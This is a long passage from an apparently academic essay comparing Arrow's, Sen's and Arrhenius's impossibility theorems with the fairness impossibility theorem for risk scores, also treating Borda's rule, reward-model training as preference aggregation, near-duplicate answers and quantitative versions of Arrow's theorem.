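Green proposes two kinds of reform. The *relational* response would reduce the difference in base rates, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing, or by decriminalising conduct that lawmakers made criminal in order to subjugate minorities. If it worked completely, base rates would be equal, which is the theorem's first exception. But this would take years, and the judge has to decide about today's defendants before then.

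The *structural* response is to make a high score less harmful. Green reports that several jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and have observed no increase in reoffending. Courts can also respond to risk with support instead of jail. These reforms don't remove the mathematical conflict, although Green describes them as an escape from the impossibility. Raghavan observes that when base rates differ, predictions of who needs support will still be miscalibrated or have unequal error rates, though we may mind less.

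Which errors matter most may also depend on what a flag leads to. If it leads to detention, group A has the stronger complaint, because the court wrongly flags 64 percent of those in the group who would not be arrested again. If it leads to help with housing or treatment, the more serious mistake is to miss someone who needed help. The court misses 4 percent of the people at risk in group A and 40 percent of those in group B.

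## Whether the four results belong to one family

Each of the four results proves that a list of attractive conditions is inconsistent. This is a weak resemblance, since any proof by contradiction has the same form. Some writers have suggested a closer one. For example, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) call their fairness result "reminiscent of Arrow's impossibility theorem" in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*. To judge such comparisons, we need to examine how the proofs work.

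### Four tests

1. Cycle: do the conditions together put some options in a circle, each at least as good as the next and one of them strictly better?
2. Several profiles: does the proof carry a conclusion from one profile to another?
3. Views: is the input what several people prefer or believe?
4. Facts: could all the conditions hold together if the facts were different?

| Test | Arrow | Sen | Arrhenius | Fairness |
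|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Yes, on some profile | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several profiles | Yes | No | No | No |
| Views | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Facts | No | No | No | Yes |

Arrow's theorem and the fairness theorem differ on every test. Arrow's proof concludes that there is a dictator, and if we rule out a dictator, the collective ranking must cycle on some profile (some links in the cycle may be ties). The fairness proof involves no ranking. It consists of two equations whose only solution is a perfect score, and we can state them using one table of scores and outcomes.

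Sen's and Arrhenius's proofs are the most alike of the four. In Sen's book example, two rights and a unanimous preference produce a cycle of comparisons, as the four conditions do in Arrhenius's simpler theorem. But Sen's comparisons depend on what Prude and Lewd want, while Arrhenius's depend on how well people's lives go, whatever those people think about population ethics.

The test about facts matters less than it seems to, because its result depends on how we state each theorem. Sen's theorem has no exceptions only because its domain includes every possible profile. Whether one actual society can respect both liberty and unanimity depends on whether its members are meddlesome. Similarly, we can remove the exceptions from the fairness theorem by requiring one scoring method to work for every pair of groups, whatever their base rates, because no such method exists. Liang and Lu (2024),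 in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, state a related result this way because they take principles of fairness to be meant for all populations. But the reworded fairness theorem still has no cycle.

### Criteria in place of people

The best argument for a larger family is that Arrow's "voters" need not be people. They can be the criteria one person uses to compare options, since each criterion gives a ranking and the person has to combine them. Kenneth May used this idea in 1954 to explain why people often have cyclic preferences when experimenters ask them about one pair of options at a time. Someone who prefers whichever option is better on more criteria can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just as a committee can.

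Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found such cycles in a widely used test of language models. On the questions about formal logic, three measures ranked three older models as follows:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two measures out of three. Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle of this kind in 51 of the test's 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but violates independence. In world history, adding a sixteenth model, Llama-2, moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had previously outranked.

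The philosopher Samir Okasha applied the same framework to science in 2011. Scientists choose between theories by their fit to the data, simplicity and scope, and Okasha argued that Arrow's theorem threatens the idea that this choice can be rational.

We could also rank risk scores in three ways: by how well calibrated they are, and by how small their gap is in each of the two balance conditions. Arrow's theorem would then be relevant to combining the three rankings. But Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan solved a different problem. They proved that no score is perfect by all three criteria, which would still be true if everyone agreed on how to weigh the imperfections.

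### Can a criterion change its mind?

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral criteria. A person might rank the same two options differently if her tastes were different, but a moral criterion can rank them only one way. Michael Morreau has made a similar point about scientific theories. If one theory is simpler than another, there is no profile in which simplicity ranks them the other way round. Arrow's proof repeatedly changes the rankings while keeping the options fixed, so it can't be carried out if each criterion has only one possible ranking.

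Hurley's objection is weaker for language models, because the same models can rank differently by accuracy in history and in logic. Each subject therefore gives its own profile. But 57 subjects give at most 57 profiles, and Arrow's theorem requires a rule that can handle every possible profile (an unrestricted domain). Gordienko and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply directly to such a test. They also consider an unrestricted domain unreasonable here, since performance measures are related in predictable ways.

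Another reply is that an impossibility can arise within a single profile. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem that replace independence with *single-profile neutrality*. Under this condition, if people's preferences between x and y have the same pattern as their preferences between z and w, the collective ranking must treat the two pairs alike.

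For example, suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 chocolates, some of which they may throw away, and each only wants to have more. Alice prefers 60 for herself and 40 for Bob, written (60, 40), to (50, 50), while Bob prefers (50, 50). If these two divisions are tied in the collective ranking, then by neutrality (59, 39) and (50, 50) are also tied, because Alice again prefers the first and Bob the second. By transitivity, (60, 40) and (59, 39) are then tied, which violates unanimity because both people prefer (60, 40). The collective ranking must therefore match either Alice's preference or Bob's. By neutrality, it must match the same person's preference whenever the two disagree, which makes that person a dictator.

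Nobody's preferences change in this proof, so Hurley's objection doesn't affect it. But neutrality is much harder to accept than independence. Under neutrality, if the ranking favours giving Alice, who has one chocolate, one of Bob's 99, it must also favour giving her Bob's last chocolate when she already has 99. The economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed neutrality with an example about chocolate in 1977, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the condition excludes ethically relevant information.

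The same problem occurs with criteria. If a scientist knows only which theory does better on each criterion, then accepting a slightly worse fit for a much simpler theory would commit her to accepting a terrible fit for a slightly simpler one. She can avoid this if she knows how large the differences are. Arrow's framework can therefore cover a single person's choice between options, but only if she can't compare a loss on one criterion with a gain on another.

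Arrow's theorem needs several profiles and Sen's needs only one, but the single-profile theorems show that this is not a deep difference. Arrow's theorem needs several because its independence condition relates pairs of profiles. If we replace independence with neutrality, one sufficiently varied profile is enough, as it is for Sen's theorem.

### Judgments and lost information

Arrow's theorem also belongs to a more general theory of *judgment aggregation*, which is about combining several people's answers to logically connected questions. Suppose a tenant owes damages if and only if her lease banned pets and she kept one. One judge thinks both conditions are met, another thinks only the first is, and a third thinks only the second is. By two votes to one on each question, the court finds that the lease banned pets, that the tenant kept one, and that she owes nothing. The majority's answers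 are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent, as in Condorcet's cycle.

*Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2005) argues that preference aggregation is a special case of judgment aggregation. A ranking can be written as a list of answers to questions such as "Is A better than B?", and transitivity is the logical connection between the answers. Independence then means that the group's answer to each question depends only on its members' answers to that question. Dietrich and List prove a general theorem about judgments and use it to derive Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties.

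Judgment aggregation theory connects Arrow's theorem to similar results about courts and expert panels. Sen's conditions also fit the theory, with each person's answer deciding certain questions. The theory doesn't extend to Arrhenius's theorem or the fairness theorem, because neither combines anybody's judgments.

The mathematician Donald Saari has argued that Arrow's and Sen's theorems both arise because their conditions discard the information that each person's preferences are transitive. In Condorcet's example, the majority for each pair is two to one. We would get the same majorities if two voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the third had the opposite preference on each pair. A rule that considers one pair at a time would produce a cycle in both cases, although a cycle is a reasonable summary only of the second.

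Saari's explanation works well for the book example. The rule never uses Prude's preference between "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it", or Lewd's preference between "nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it". If we reverse these two preferences, both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", "Lewd reads it" to "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" to "Prude reads it". The collective cycle then matches each man's own preferences. The rule can't distinguish these two men with cyclic preferences from the original Prude and Lewd.

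But recovering the lost information helps more with Arrow's theorem than with Sen's. Borda's points method uses whole rankings and always gives an ordering, so it is at least a serious candidate for a voting rule. In Sen's theorem, we already know that Prude's preferences are transitive, but that doesn't help us decide whether his right or the unanimous preference should prevail. Saari's explanation also has no counterpart in population ethics, where Arrhenius's theorems hold even if we know everything about everyone's welfare.

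### An Arrow theorem for machine learning

Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proves a theorem about learning from several sources of data, or *environments*, such as hospitals in different countries. A learning algorithm has to choose one of several models, and each model has an average error in each environment. Muandet wants an algorithm whose choices follow an ordering of the models and that meets four further conditions:

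1. If one model has a lower error than another in every environment, the algorithm prefers it.
2. Its choice between models depends only on how the environments rank those models.
3. Its choices stay the same if we rescale the errors in any environment separately.
4. No single environment always determines the choice.

No algorithm can meet all of these conditions, and without the last one, the only algorithms left are those that minimise the error in one environment and ignore the rest. The proof finds smaller and smaller decisive sets of environments, as Arrow's proof does with groups of people, and Muandet calls the theorem a "reincarnation" of Arrow's. (He states it for three or more environments, but the argument already works for two if there are at least three models.)

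This result's connection to Arrow's theorem is much closer than an analogy. The proof is almost the same, except that environments replace voters and errors replace preferences. Hurley's objection is also less of a problem here, because a hospital's data can change, and the ranking of the same models can change as a result.

Muandet applies the theorem to fairness by treating demographic groups as environments. Under the first three conditions, the algorithm can then serve only one group, even before anyone imposes a fairness criterion. He notes that this result differs from Chouldechova's and from that of Kleinberg and colleagues. Allowing the developer to compare error rates across groups, as ProPublica did, avoids Muandet's impossibility but not theirs. She can then choose the model whose highest group error is as low as possible, so no group is a dictator, but calibration and the two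 balance conditions still conflict.

### Welfare and the fairness theorem

The fairness theorem might still be indirectly about people's preferences, if statistical criteria express what people want from a decision. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, partly confirm this. They call an algorithm *envy free* if, before it classifies them, nobody would prefer to belong to the other group, and *prejudice free* if nobody would prefer this afterwards, given the decision they received.

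In the two-group example from the previous section, a member of group A who won't be rearrested has a 64 percent chance of being flagged but would have only a 10 percent chance in group B, so she has good reason to envy that group. Once the court has flagged her, however, changing groups would not improve what others can infer about her, because in both groups 60 percent of flagged people are rearrested. The court's procedure is therefore prejudice free but not envy free.

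Patty and Penn prove that this holds generally for yes-or-no decisions. If people's preferences don't depend on their group, an algorithm is envy free exactly when its error rates are equal across groups. If what others infer from a decision matters equally in both groups, an algorithm is prejudice free exactly when a flag, or its absence, means the same thing in both groups. So an algorithm generally can't be both envy free and prejudice free.

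If employers penalize Black applicants more than white applicants for a high risk score, the score can mean the same thing for both groups and Black defendants can still wish they belonged to the other group. The equivalence between envy freeness and equal error rates fails when there are three or more possible decisions. Patty and Penn show that even accuracy has no fixed connection with welfare, since a person who will be rearrested may prefer an inaccurate prediction.

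Liang and Lu reach a more negative conclusion by comparing statistical criteria with *social welfare*, a total of how well off groups are that may give extra weight to the worse-off group. Suppose 80 percent of one group need a treatment and 80 percent of an equally large group don't, and a doctor knows only which group each patient belongs to. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second is right for 80 percent of patients in each group. To equalise the error rates, the doctor would have to treat the same share of each group and would be right only half the time overall. Someone who cares about equality between the groups has no reason to prefer this, because both groups were already doing equally well.

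Liang and Lu prove that for any such measure of welfare and any of four common criteria, including equal error rates, the two lead to different decisions in some population. This is compatible with Patty and Penn's result, because a rule can remove envy without making people better off. In the doctor's case, a sick member of the second group envies the first group, and equal error rates remove the envy by making treatment no better than a lottery.

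When we state the fairness theorem in terms of welfare, each person compares her own prospects in two groups. Nobody has to combine these comparisons into a collective ranking, so the theorem still isn't about combining preferences.

The result that Mashiat and colleagues compared with Arrow's is of the same kind. They measure whether homeless services treat groups fairly in two ways. One compares how much each group gains over the least helpful service, and the other compares how far each group falls short of its most helpful service. Suppose the most helpful service would raise the chance of leaving homelessness, relative to the least helpful, by 40 percentage points for families and 20 for single people. If both groups gain 15 points, families fall short by 25 and single people by 5. The gain and the shortfall add up to the largest possible gain, so both can be equal across groups only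 if the groups' largest possible gains are equal on average.

Mashiat and colleagues found this conflict in real records, where the two measures gave different results on whether a homelessness system favoured households with or without children. The conflict arises from subtraction and does not resemble Arrow's argument. It is closer to Chouldechova's identity, in which different base rates prevent other quantities from matching.

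### Which resemblances are real

The four results do share one feature that an ordinary contradiction may lack. If we remove any one of a theorem's conditions, the others can all hold. This is least obvious for the fairness theorem, so consider an example in which 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B have the outcome. Everyone in group A gets a score of 0.5. In group B, 400 of the 1,000 people get 0.5, and the other 600, none of whom will have the outcome, get 0. The scores are calibrated, and people with the outcome average 0.5 in both groups. Only balance for people without the outcome fails, because they average 0.5 in group A and 0.125 in group B. A similar example satisfies calibration and balance for people without the outcome, but not balance for people with it. Giving everyone the same score satisfies both balance conditions but not calibration.

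In each case we have a real choice about which condition to give up, but the four results fall into two families. Arrow's, Sen's and Arrhenius's theorems are about rankings that contain cycles, and Arrow's and Sen's are also about combining people's views. The fairness theorem belongs with results like the one about homeless services, where an equation connects several quantities and a difference between groups prevents all of them from being equal across the groups. Breaking a cycle can't resolve that conflict, because the conflict doesn't come from a cycle.

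## Weakening a condition

The most direct response to an impossibility theorem is to weaken one of its conditions. In population ethics this has mostly led to further impossibilities, since Arrhenius repeatedly weakened his conditions and still found contradictions. But limiting unanimity removes Sen's paradox if rights are coherent and one person is willing to give way. For Arrow's theorem and the fairness theorem, the result depends on which condition we weaken.

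### Arrow's theorem without unanimity

Weakening unanimity in Arrow's theorem admits few additional rules. In 1972 the economist Robert Wilson replaced it with *citizens' sovereignty*, which requires only that the rule not rank one option strictly above another in every profile. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2009) restates his result. If a rule meets this condition, independence, collective ordering and unrestricted domain, it either always declares all the options tied, always follows one person's strict preferences, or always reverses them. *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (Mossel, 2009) proves that when ties are impossible, a similar condition leaves exactly two rules per voter, one that copies the voter's ranking and one that reverses it.

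Wilson then dropped the condition altogether. Suppose the rule ranks A at least as high as B in one profile, and B at least as high as C in another. In some third profile, people have the same preferences about A and B as in the first, and about B and C as in the second. By independence both rankings carry over, so by transitivity the rule ranks A at least as high as C there. The rule therefore sorts the options into classes and ranks the classes in the same way whatever people prefer. Within a class of three or more options, the rule again either always ties them all or always follows, or always reverses, one person's preferences.

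A class of two leaves more freedom. For example, a rule could always rank A and B above C and D, and use majority vote to order A against B and C against D. This rule has no dictator and violates only unanimity, but it is of little use when everyone prefers C to A, because it still ranks A above C.

### Weaker versions of independence

Weakening independence is much more productive. Suppose 100 voters rank three options, and Borda's rule gives 2 points to each voter's first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the third.

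| | 45 voters | 55 voters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | A, C, B | B, A, C | 145 | 110 | 45 |
| Second profile | A, B, C | B, A, C | 145 | 155 | 0 |

Every voter ranks A and B in the same order in both profiles, yet A beats B in the first and loses to B in the second. Independence prohibits this. The economist Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, thinks it should be allowed, because the position of C is evidence about how much the 45 voters care about the choice between A and B. Of any three levels of satisfaction, the highest and lowest are further apart than either neighbouring pair. A and B occupy the highest and lowest levels if C lies between them, and neighbouring levels otherwise. An observer who can't tell the options apart in advance should therefore expect a larger gap between A and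 B when C is in the middle.

Pearce used similar reasoning to reject independence, but Maskin replaces it with a weaker condition, *modified independence*. This requires the collective ranking of two options to be the same in two profiles if each person ranks the pair the same way in both and puts the same number of other options between them. Borda's rule satisfies this condition because each ballot gives the higher of two options a lead of one point, plus one more for every option in between, and nothing else on the ballot affects their collective ranking.

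Plurality voting, which counts only first places, fails even the weaker condition, modified independence. Maskin gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. In it, 40 percent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins with 40 percent of first places. If the voters who ranked Rubio first move Rubio to last place, Kasich wins with 60 percent. These voters do not rank Rubio between Trump and Kasich before or after the change, so modified independence requires the order of Trump and Kasich to stay the same. The condition therefore still rules out this kind of spoiler.

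Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies modified independence and a few conditions that nearly all familiar voting rules meet, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. Gendler shows in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) that fewer conditions are enough when there are at least four options and finitely many voters. In that case, only Borda's rule, its reverse and a permanent tie satisfy modified independence and the two kinds of equal treatment, and requiring unanimity excludes the last two. With exactly three options, Gendler's *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) shows that other rules also satisfy these conditions, some of them far from Borda's. Maskin excludes these rules by requiring that if several separate groups of voters produce the same strict ranking, its top option also wins when the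 groups vote together.

So a modest change to one condition takes us from no acceptable rule to exactly one. But in the first profile that rule puts A first, although 55 of the 100 voters prefer B. The rule is also easy to manipulate. If the second profile contains everyone's true preferences, the 45 voters can elect A by pretending to like C better than B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda reportedly replied indignantly that his scheme was intended for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had proposed the same method centuries earlier, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth and strip themselves of all sins.

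The economist Marc Fleurbaey instead recommends *weak independence*, a condition he attributes to Hansson and to Pazner. Under this condition, the ranking of two options may also depend on which other options each person finds exactly as good as one of them. The encyclopedia uses an example to explain why this matters. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and both always want more. If we gave Ann one of Bob's apples and one of his oranges, Ann would like the change and Bob would not.

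Suppose first that both people find the two present baskets equally good. Neither envies the other now, but after the transfer Bob would envy Ann. Suppose instead that both would find the two baskets equally good after the transfer. Then Ann envies Bob now, and the transfer would end her envy. Someone who wants to avoid envy would reject the transfer in the first case and approve it in the second. Independence rules out this pair of judgements, because Ann favours the transfer and Bob opposes it in both cases. Weak independence allows it, because the cases differ in which baskets each person finds equally good.

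This helps with dividing goods but not with most elections. If voters rank the candidates without ties, weak independence requires just as much as Arrow's condition, so his theorem applies again.

### Reward models and Borda's rule

Developers who train reward models on human comparisons have usually given up independence already. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the theorem behind this. It concerns the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and predicts that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability

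$$\sigma(r(y)-r(z)), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time, and the larger the difference in rewards, the more certain the prediction that the higher-reward answer will win. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the developer can set each answer's reward freely and has enough data to know, for every pair of answers $y$ and $z$ to a question, the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, written $P(y \succ z)$. An answer's *Borda score* is the probability that a random rater prefers it to an answer drawn at random from the pool used for comparisons. By the theorem, the best-fitting rewards rank the answers exactly by their Borda scores.

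The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in $r(y)$ can't improve the predictions, so the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero. This gives

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma(r(y)-r(z)) \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z).$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side increases with $r(y)$, and it is the same function of $r(y)$ for every answer because $z$ always ranges over the whole pool. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

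We can see the effect by treating the first profile above as 100 raters' opinions about three answers.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Best-fitting prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 45% | 63% |
| A or C | 100% | 82% |
| B or C | 55% | 73% |

No rewards fit all three pairs, so training matches each answer's average win rate instead. For example, A wins 72.5 percent of its comparisons in both columns. But the reward model predicts that most raters prefer A to B, although most prefer B.

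Many developers first replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting the model to these labels gives *Copeland's rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, B beats both other answers by 55 to 45, so it now comes first, and the assistant learns to give a different answer.

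Borda's rule favours answers that many people find acceptable, and its critics complain that this puts bland answers ahead of ones that people either love or hate. The rule violates independence but satisfies unanimity, whereas a real reward model may violate both. The model computes every reward from the same parameters, so it can't adjust the reward for one answer without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater if its rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features. This can happen because the weights that would rank the pair correctly may fit too many other comparisons badly.

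### Near-duplicate answers

The winner under Borda's rule also depends on which answers are in the pool. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, 25 rank them B, A, C, and 15 rank them B, C, A. With answers worth 2, 1 and 0 points, A beats B by 145 to 140. If a paraphrase of C, the least popular answer, is added and every rater places it next to the original, the four answers are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. B then beats A by 240 to 230, although no rater has changed how they rank A, B and C.

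The result changes because the 15 raters who rank A last now put two answers between B and A instead of one, so each of their ballots gives B a lead of three points instead of two. Maskin's argument doesn't justify the extra point, because it assumes that we can't tell the options apart. If we know that the new answer is a paraphrase of C, we learn nothing more from its position about how much these raters prefer B to A. This problem is common because language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

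According to Halpern and colleagues, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard Bradley–Terry training has this flaw and offers a possible solution. Under the solution, a near-duplicate should receive almost the same reward as the original, and adding it should leave other rewards almost unchanged. The method represents possible answers as points in space and weights each answer in the pool by the share of that space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. If A, B and C started with equal weights, C and its paraphrase would split C's share, and A would stay ahead of B.

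Their guarantee assumes that raters' preferences change gradually between nearby answers. It also requires the developer to choose a measure of distance, and a poor choice could treat an answer and its negation as near-duplicates because they differ only by the word "not".

Taking majorities first does not solve the problem. In Condorcet's cycle, Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. Adding a copy of C that ties with the original puts B first, because B beats both versions.

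### Weaker fairness conditions

The fairness theorem requires each of two kinds of error to be equal across groups. In 2017 the computer scientist Geoff Pleiss and his colleagues kept calibration but equalised only a single measure that combines the two. In the earlier two-group example, people without the outcome score too high by an average of 0.42 in group A and 0.15 in group B, while people with it fall short of 1 by an average of 0.42 and 0.60. If the combined measure is simply the sum of the two errors, it is 0.84 in group A and 0.75 in group B.

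We can equalise the costs by making the tool worse for group B. Suppose we give a random 36 percent of its members a score of 0.2, the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because about 20 percent of those people have the outcome. Giving everyone in group B this score would raise the group's cost from 0.75 to 1, so giving it to 36 percent raises the cost to 0.84.

Achieving equality this way has serious drawbacks. It does not improve any prediction about group A, and 360 people in group B no longer receive an individual assessment. It also widens one of the original gaps, because people with the outcome in group B now fall short by 0.67 instead of 0.60, compared with 0.42 in group A.

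*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) requires the score to be calibrated, but requires equal error rates only in the decisions based on it. Suppose a more accurate tool gives these scores, and a court flags everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 people at 0.89, 400 with the outcome | 240 people at 0.67, 160 with the outcome |
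| Not flagged | 550 people at 0.18, 100 with the outcome | 760 people at 0.05, 40 with the outcome |

The scores are calibrated, apart from rounding, and both groups have a false positive rate of 10 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent. This is consistent with Chouldechova's identity because precision differs between the groups, with a flag meaning an 89 percent risk in group A and 67 percent in group B. The court can see this difference from the scores. The balance conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues still fail.

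Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, credit Reich and Vijaykumar with necessary and sufficient conditions for such scores to exist. If the cutoff is the same for everyone, the tool must be able to achieve the same pair of error rates in both groups. In each group, the share of people with the outcome must also be at or above the cutoff among those flagged and below it among the rest. The developer can then give one score to everyone flagged in a group and another score to the rest of that group.

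The original tool, which scored everyone 0.6 or 0.1, can't meet this requirement unless the court flags everyone or nobody. Whatever equal error rates we choose, at least 30 percent of the unflagged people in group A have the outcome, and at most 28 percent of the flagged people in group B do. The cutoff would have to be above the first figure but not above the second, so no cutoff works. Even when the method works, it may require the developer to hide information by merging different scores, and it relies on the court using the expected cutoff. If the court in the table raised its cutoff to 0.7, it would flag the same 450 people in group A but nobody in group B.

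Weakening calibration can leave the conflict in place. Suppose we require only that the groups' average scores differ by as much as their base rates do. This is a much weaker condition, since a calibrated score would still meet it if we subtracted 0.05 from every prediction. But the proof of the fairness theorem uses calibration only to establish this difference, so a score that also meets both balance conditions must still be perfect. Smola and Smola cite a 2024 result by Stewart and colleagues that equal error rates conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

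Penn and Patty question a different assumption, that base rates are fixed. In their model, people choose how to behave partly based on what will happen if they are flagged. An institution first equalises the error rates, using some randomness, and then adjusts the penalties or rewards until both groups behave alike. Base rates are then equal, so precision is equal too, but the same decision may carry a heavier penalty in one group than in the other. If we also require equal penalties and a further condition on incentives, the conditions again can't always be met together, though Penn and Patty find many cases in which they can.

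## Approximate versions: how large the violations must be

Besides weakening a condition, we can keep it and ask that it hold only nearly or usually. Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a rule meeting the other conditions produces a cycle on at least one profile. With 100 voters who rank three options without ties, there are 6¹⁰⁰ profiles, a 78-digit number, and if only one of them led to a cycle, nobody would ever see it. Similarly, few people would object if two groups' error rates differed by half a percentage point. The exact theorems don't show whether violations can be this small.

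### How often majority voting cycles

How often a rule fails depends on how likely each profile is. Most of the results below assume *impartial culture*, which means that each voter independently picks a strict ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. For three voters and three options, the 12 profiles out of 216 that produce cycles, mentioned earlier, then have a combined probability of 5.6 percent.

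The majority's preferences form a cycle if it gives the same answer to all three of these questions: does it prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A? A single voter gives the same answer to the first two only if her ranking is ABC or CBA, which is two of the six rankings, so her answers have a correlation of −1/3. With many voters, the majority's margins on these two questions are approximately normally distributed with the same correlation, and they have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(−1/3)/π, or about 0.392. The same is true of any other two of the questions.

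A cycle gives three matching pairs of answers, and any other result gives exactly one. If $p$ is the chance of a cycle, then

$$3p + (1-p) = 3 \times 0.392,$$

so $p$ is about 0.088. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, gives an equivalent calculation and traces it to a 1952 paper by Guilbaud. Adding voters therefore makes cycles slightly more common, not less.

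### Rules that rarely cycle

In 2002, the mathematician Gil Kalai asked whether another rule that satisfies independence could do much better, and answered the question for *balanced* rules, which rank any option above any other exactly half the time. Mossel (2009) restates the result in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*. If a balanced rule for three options cycles with probability less than ε, it agrees with a dictatorship (or the reverse of one) on all but a share $K\varepsilon$ of profiles, where the constant $K$ does not depend on the number of voters.

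Unbalanced rules can also avoid cycles by always ranking one option first or last. As the previous section explained, the only other rules for three options that satisfy independence and never produce ties or cycles copy or reverse one person's ranking. Mossel proved that any rule that satisfies independence and very rarely produces cycles must be close to one of these rules, however many voters there are. He also extended the result to more than three options.

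In one step of his proof, voter 1 can change the collective ranking of A and B, given everyone else's ballots, and voter 2 can change that of B and C. Voter 1 can put C at the top or bottom of her ballot and swap A and B. Voter 2 can put A at the top or bottom of his and swap B and C. Neither swap changes anyone's preference between A and C, so by independence the collective ranking of A and C stays fixed, and the two voters can arrange the other two rankings to complete a cycle. At least one of their 36 possible combinations of ballots therefore produces a cycle, so if they are often in this position, cycles can't be very rare.

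A rule that rarely cycles therefore cannot give one voter much influence over one pair of options and another voter much influence over a different pair. If one voter has nearly all the influence, the rule is close to a dictatorship. If nobody has much influence, we can use normal distributions again, as for majority voting, to show that cycles remain common unless one option is nearly always at the top or bottom.

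Keller (2010) greatly improved the bound in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. For three options, the table gives the minimum chance of a cycle under a rule that differs from every trivial rule on at least a fraction ε of profiles. Each $C$ is some positive constant.

| Result | Rules covered | Chance of a cycle is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai | Balanced | $C\varepsilon$ |
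| Mossel | All that satisfy independence | $\exp(-C/\varepsilon^{21})$ |
| Keller | All that satisfy independence | $C\varepsilon^{3}$ |

The cube in the last row is the right power, apart from logarithmic factors. Keller shows this with rules such as one that always ranks B above A. It also ranks B above C, and C above A, unless an unusually large majority disagrees, which happens for each pair in a share ε of profiles. A cycle requires both exceptions at once. This would have probability ε² if they were independent, but the correlation of −1/3 makes them less likely to occur together, which lowers the probability to about ε³. If ε is 1 percent, the rule cycles on only a few profiles in a million. It does this by putting B first about 99 percent of the time, whatever the voters want.

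Keller admits that the constant in his general bound is extremely low, so the bound gives no useful figure for an actual election. The result for balanced rules under which no single voter has much influence is more informative. According to Mossel, later work proved Kalai's conjecture that majority voting is the least likely of these rules to produce a cycle. In a large electorate, then, the chance of a cycle under any such rule can't be much below 8.8 percent.

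These figures depend on the distribution of the random rankings. Mossel extends his theorem to other distributions, but voters must still choose independently, and each ranking must be as likely as its reverse. Real electorates need not meet either requirement. The theorems also require independence of irrelevant alternatives to hold exactly, so they don't apply to Borda's points method, which violates that condition but never cycles and is far from trivial.

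Sen's paradox behaves differently as the number of people grows. If Prude and Lewd have random rankings of the three outcomes, their rights and unanimity exclude every outcome in 2 of the 36 profiles, namely the one in Sen's example and the one with both rankings reversed. Now add ten people who have no rights in the matter but must agree before unanimity applies. If each is equally likely to prefer Prude or Lewd to read the book, the chance of a conflict falls from 1 in 18 to 1 in 18,432. (Population axiologies have no voters to randomise, though Eckersley has derived a probability bound for uncertain rankings of populations.)

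### How often a false ballot pays

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that some voter in some profile can gain by lying. We can measure how often this happens by drawing a random profile, picking a voter at random and replacing her ballot with a random one. The misreport succeeds if she ranked the new winner above the old one on her original ballot.

Suppose three people vote by plurality among A, B and C, with ties broken alphabetically. A false ballot can help only if each candidate has one vote, in which case A wins. If the person who voted for B ranks A last, she can vote for C instead, and C wins. Likewise, the person who voted for C can make B win if she ranks A last. At least one of them can gain this way in 36 of the 216 possible preference profiles, or one in six. Replacing a random voter's ballot with a random ranking helps that voter 2.5 percent of the time.

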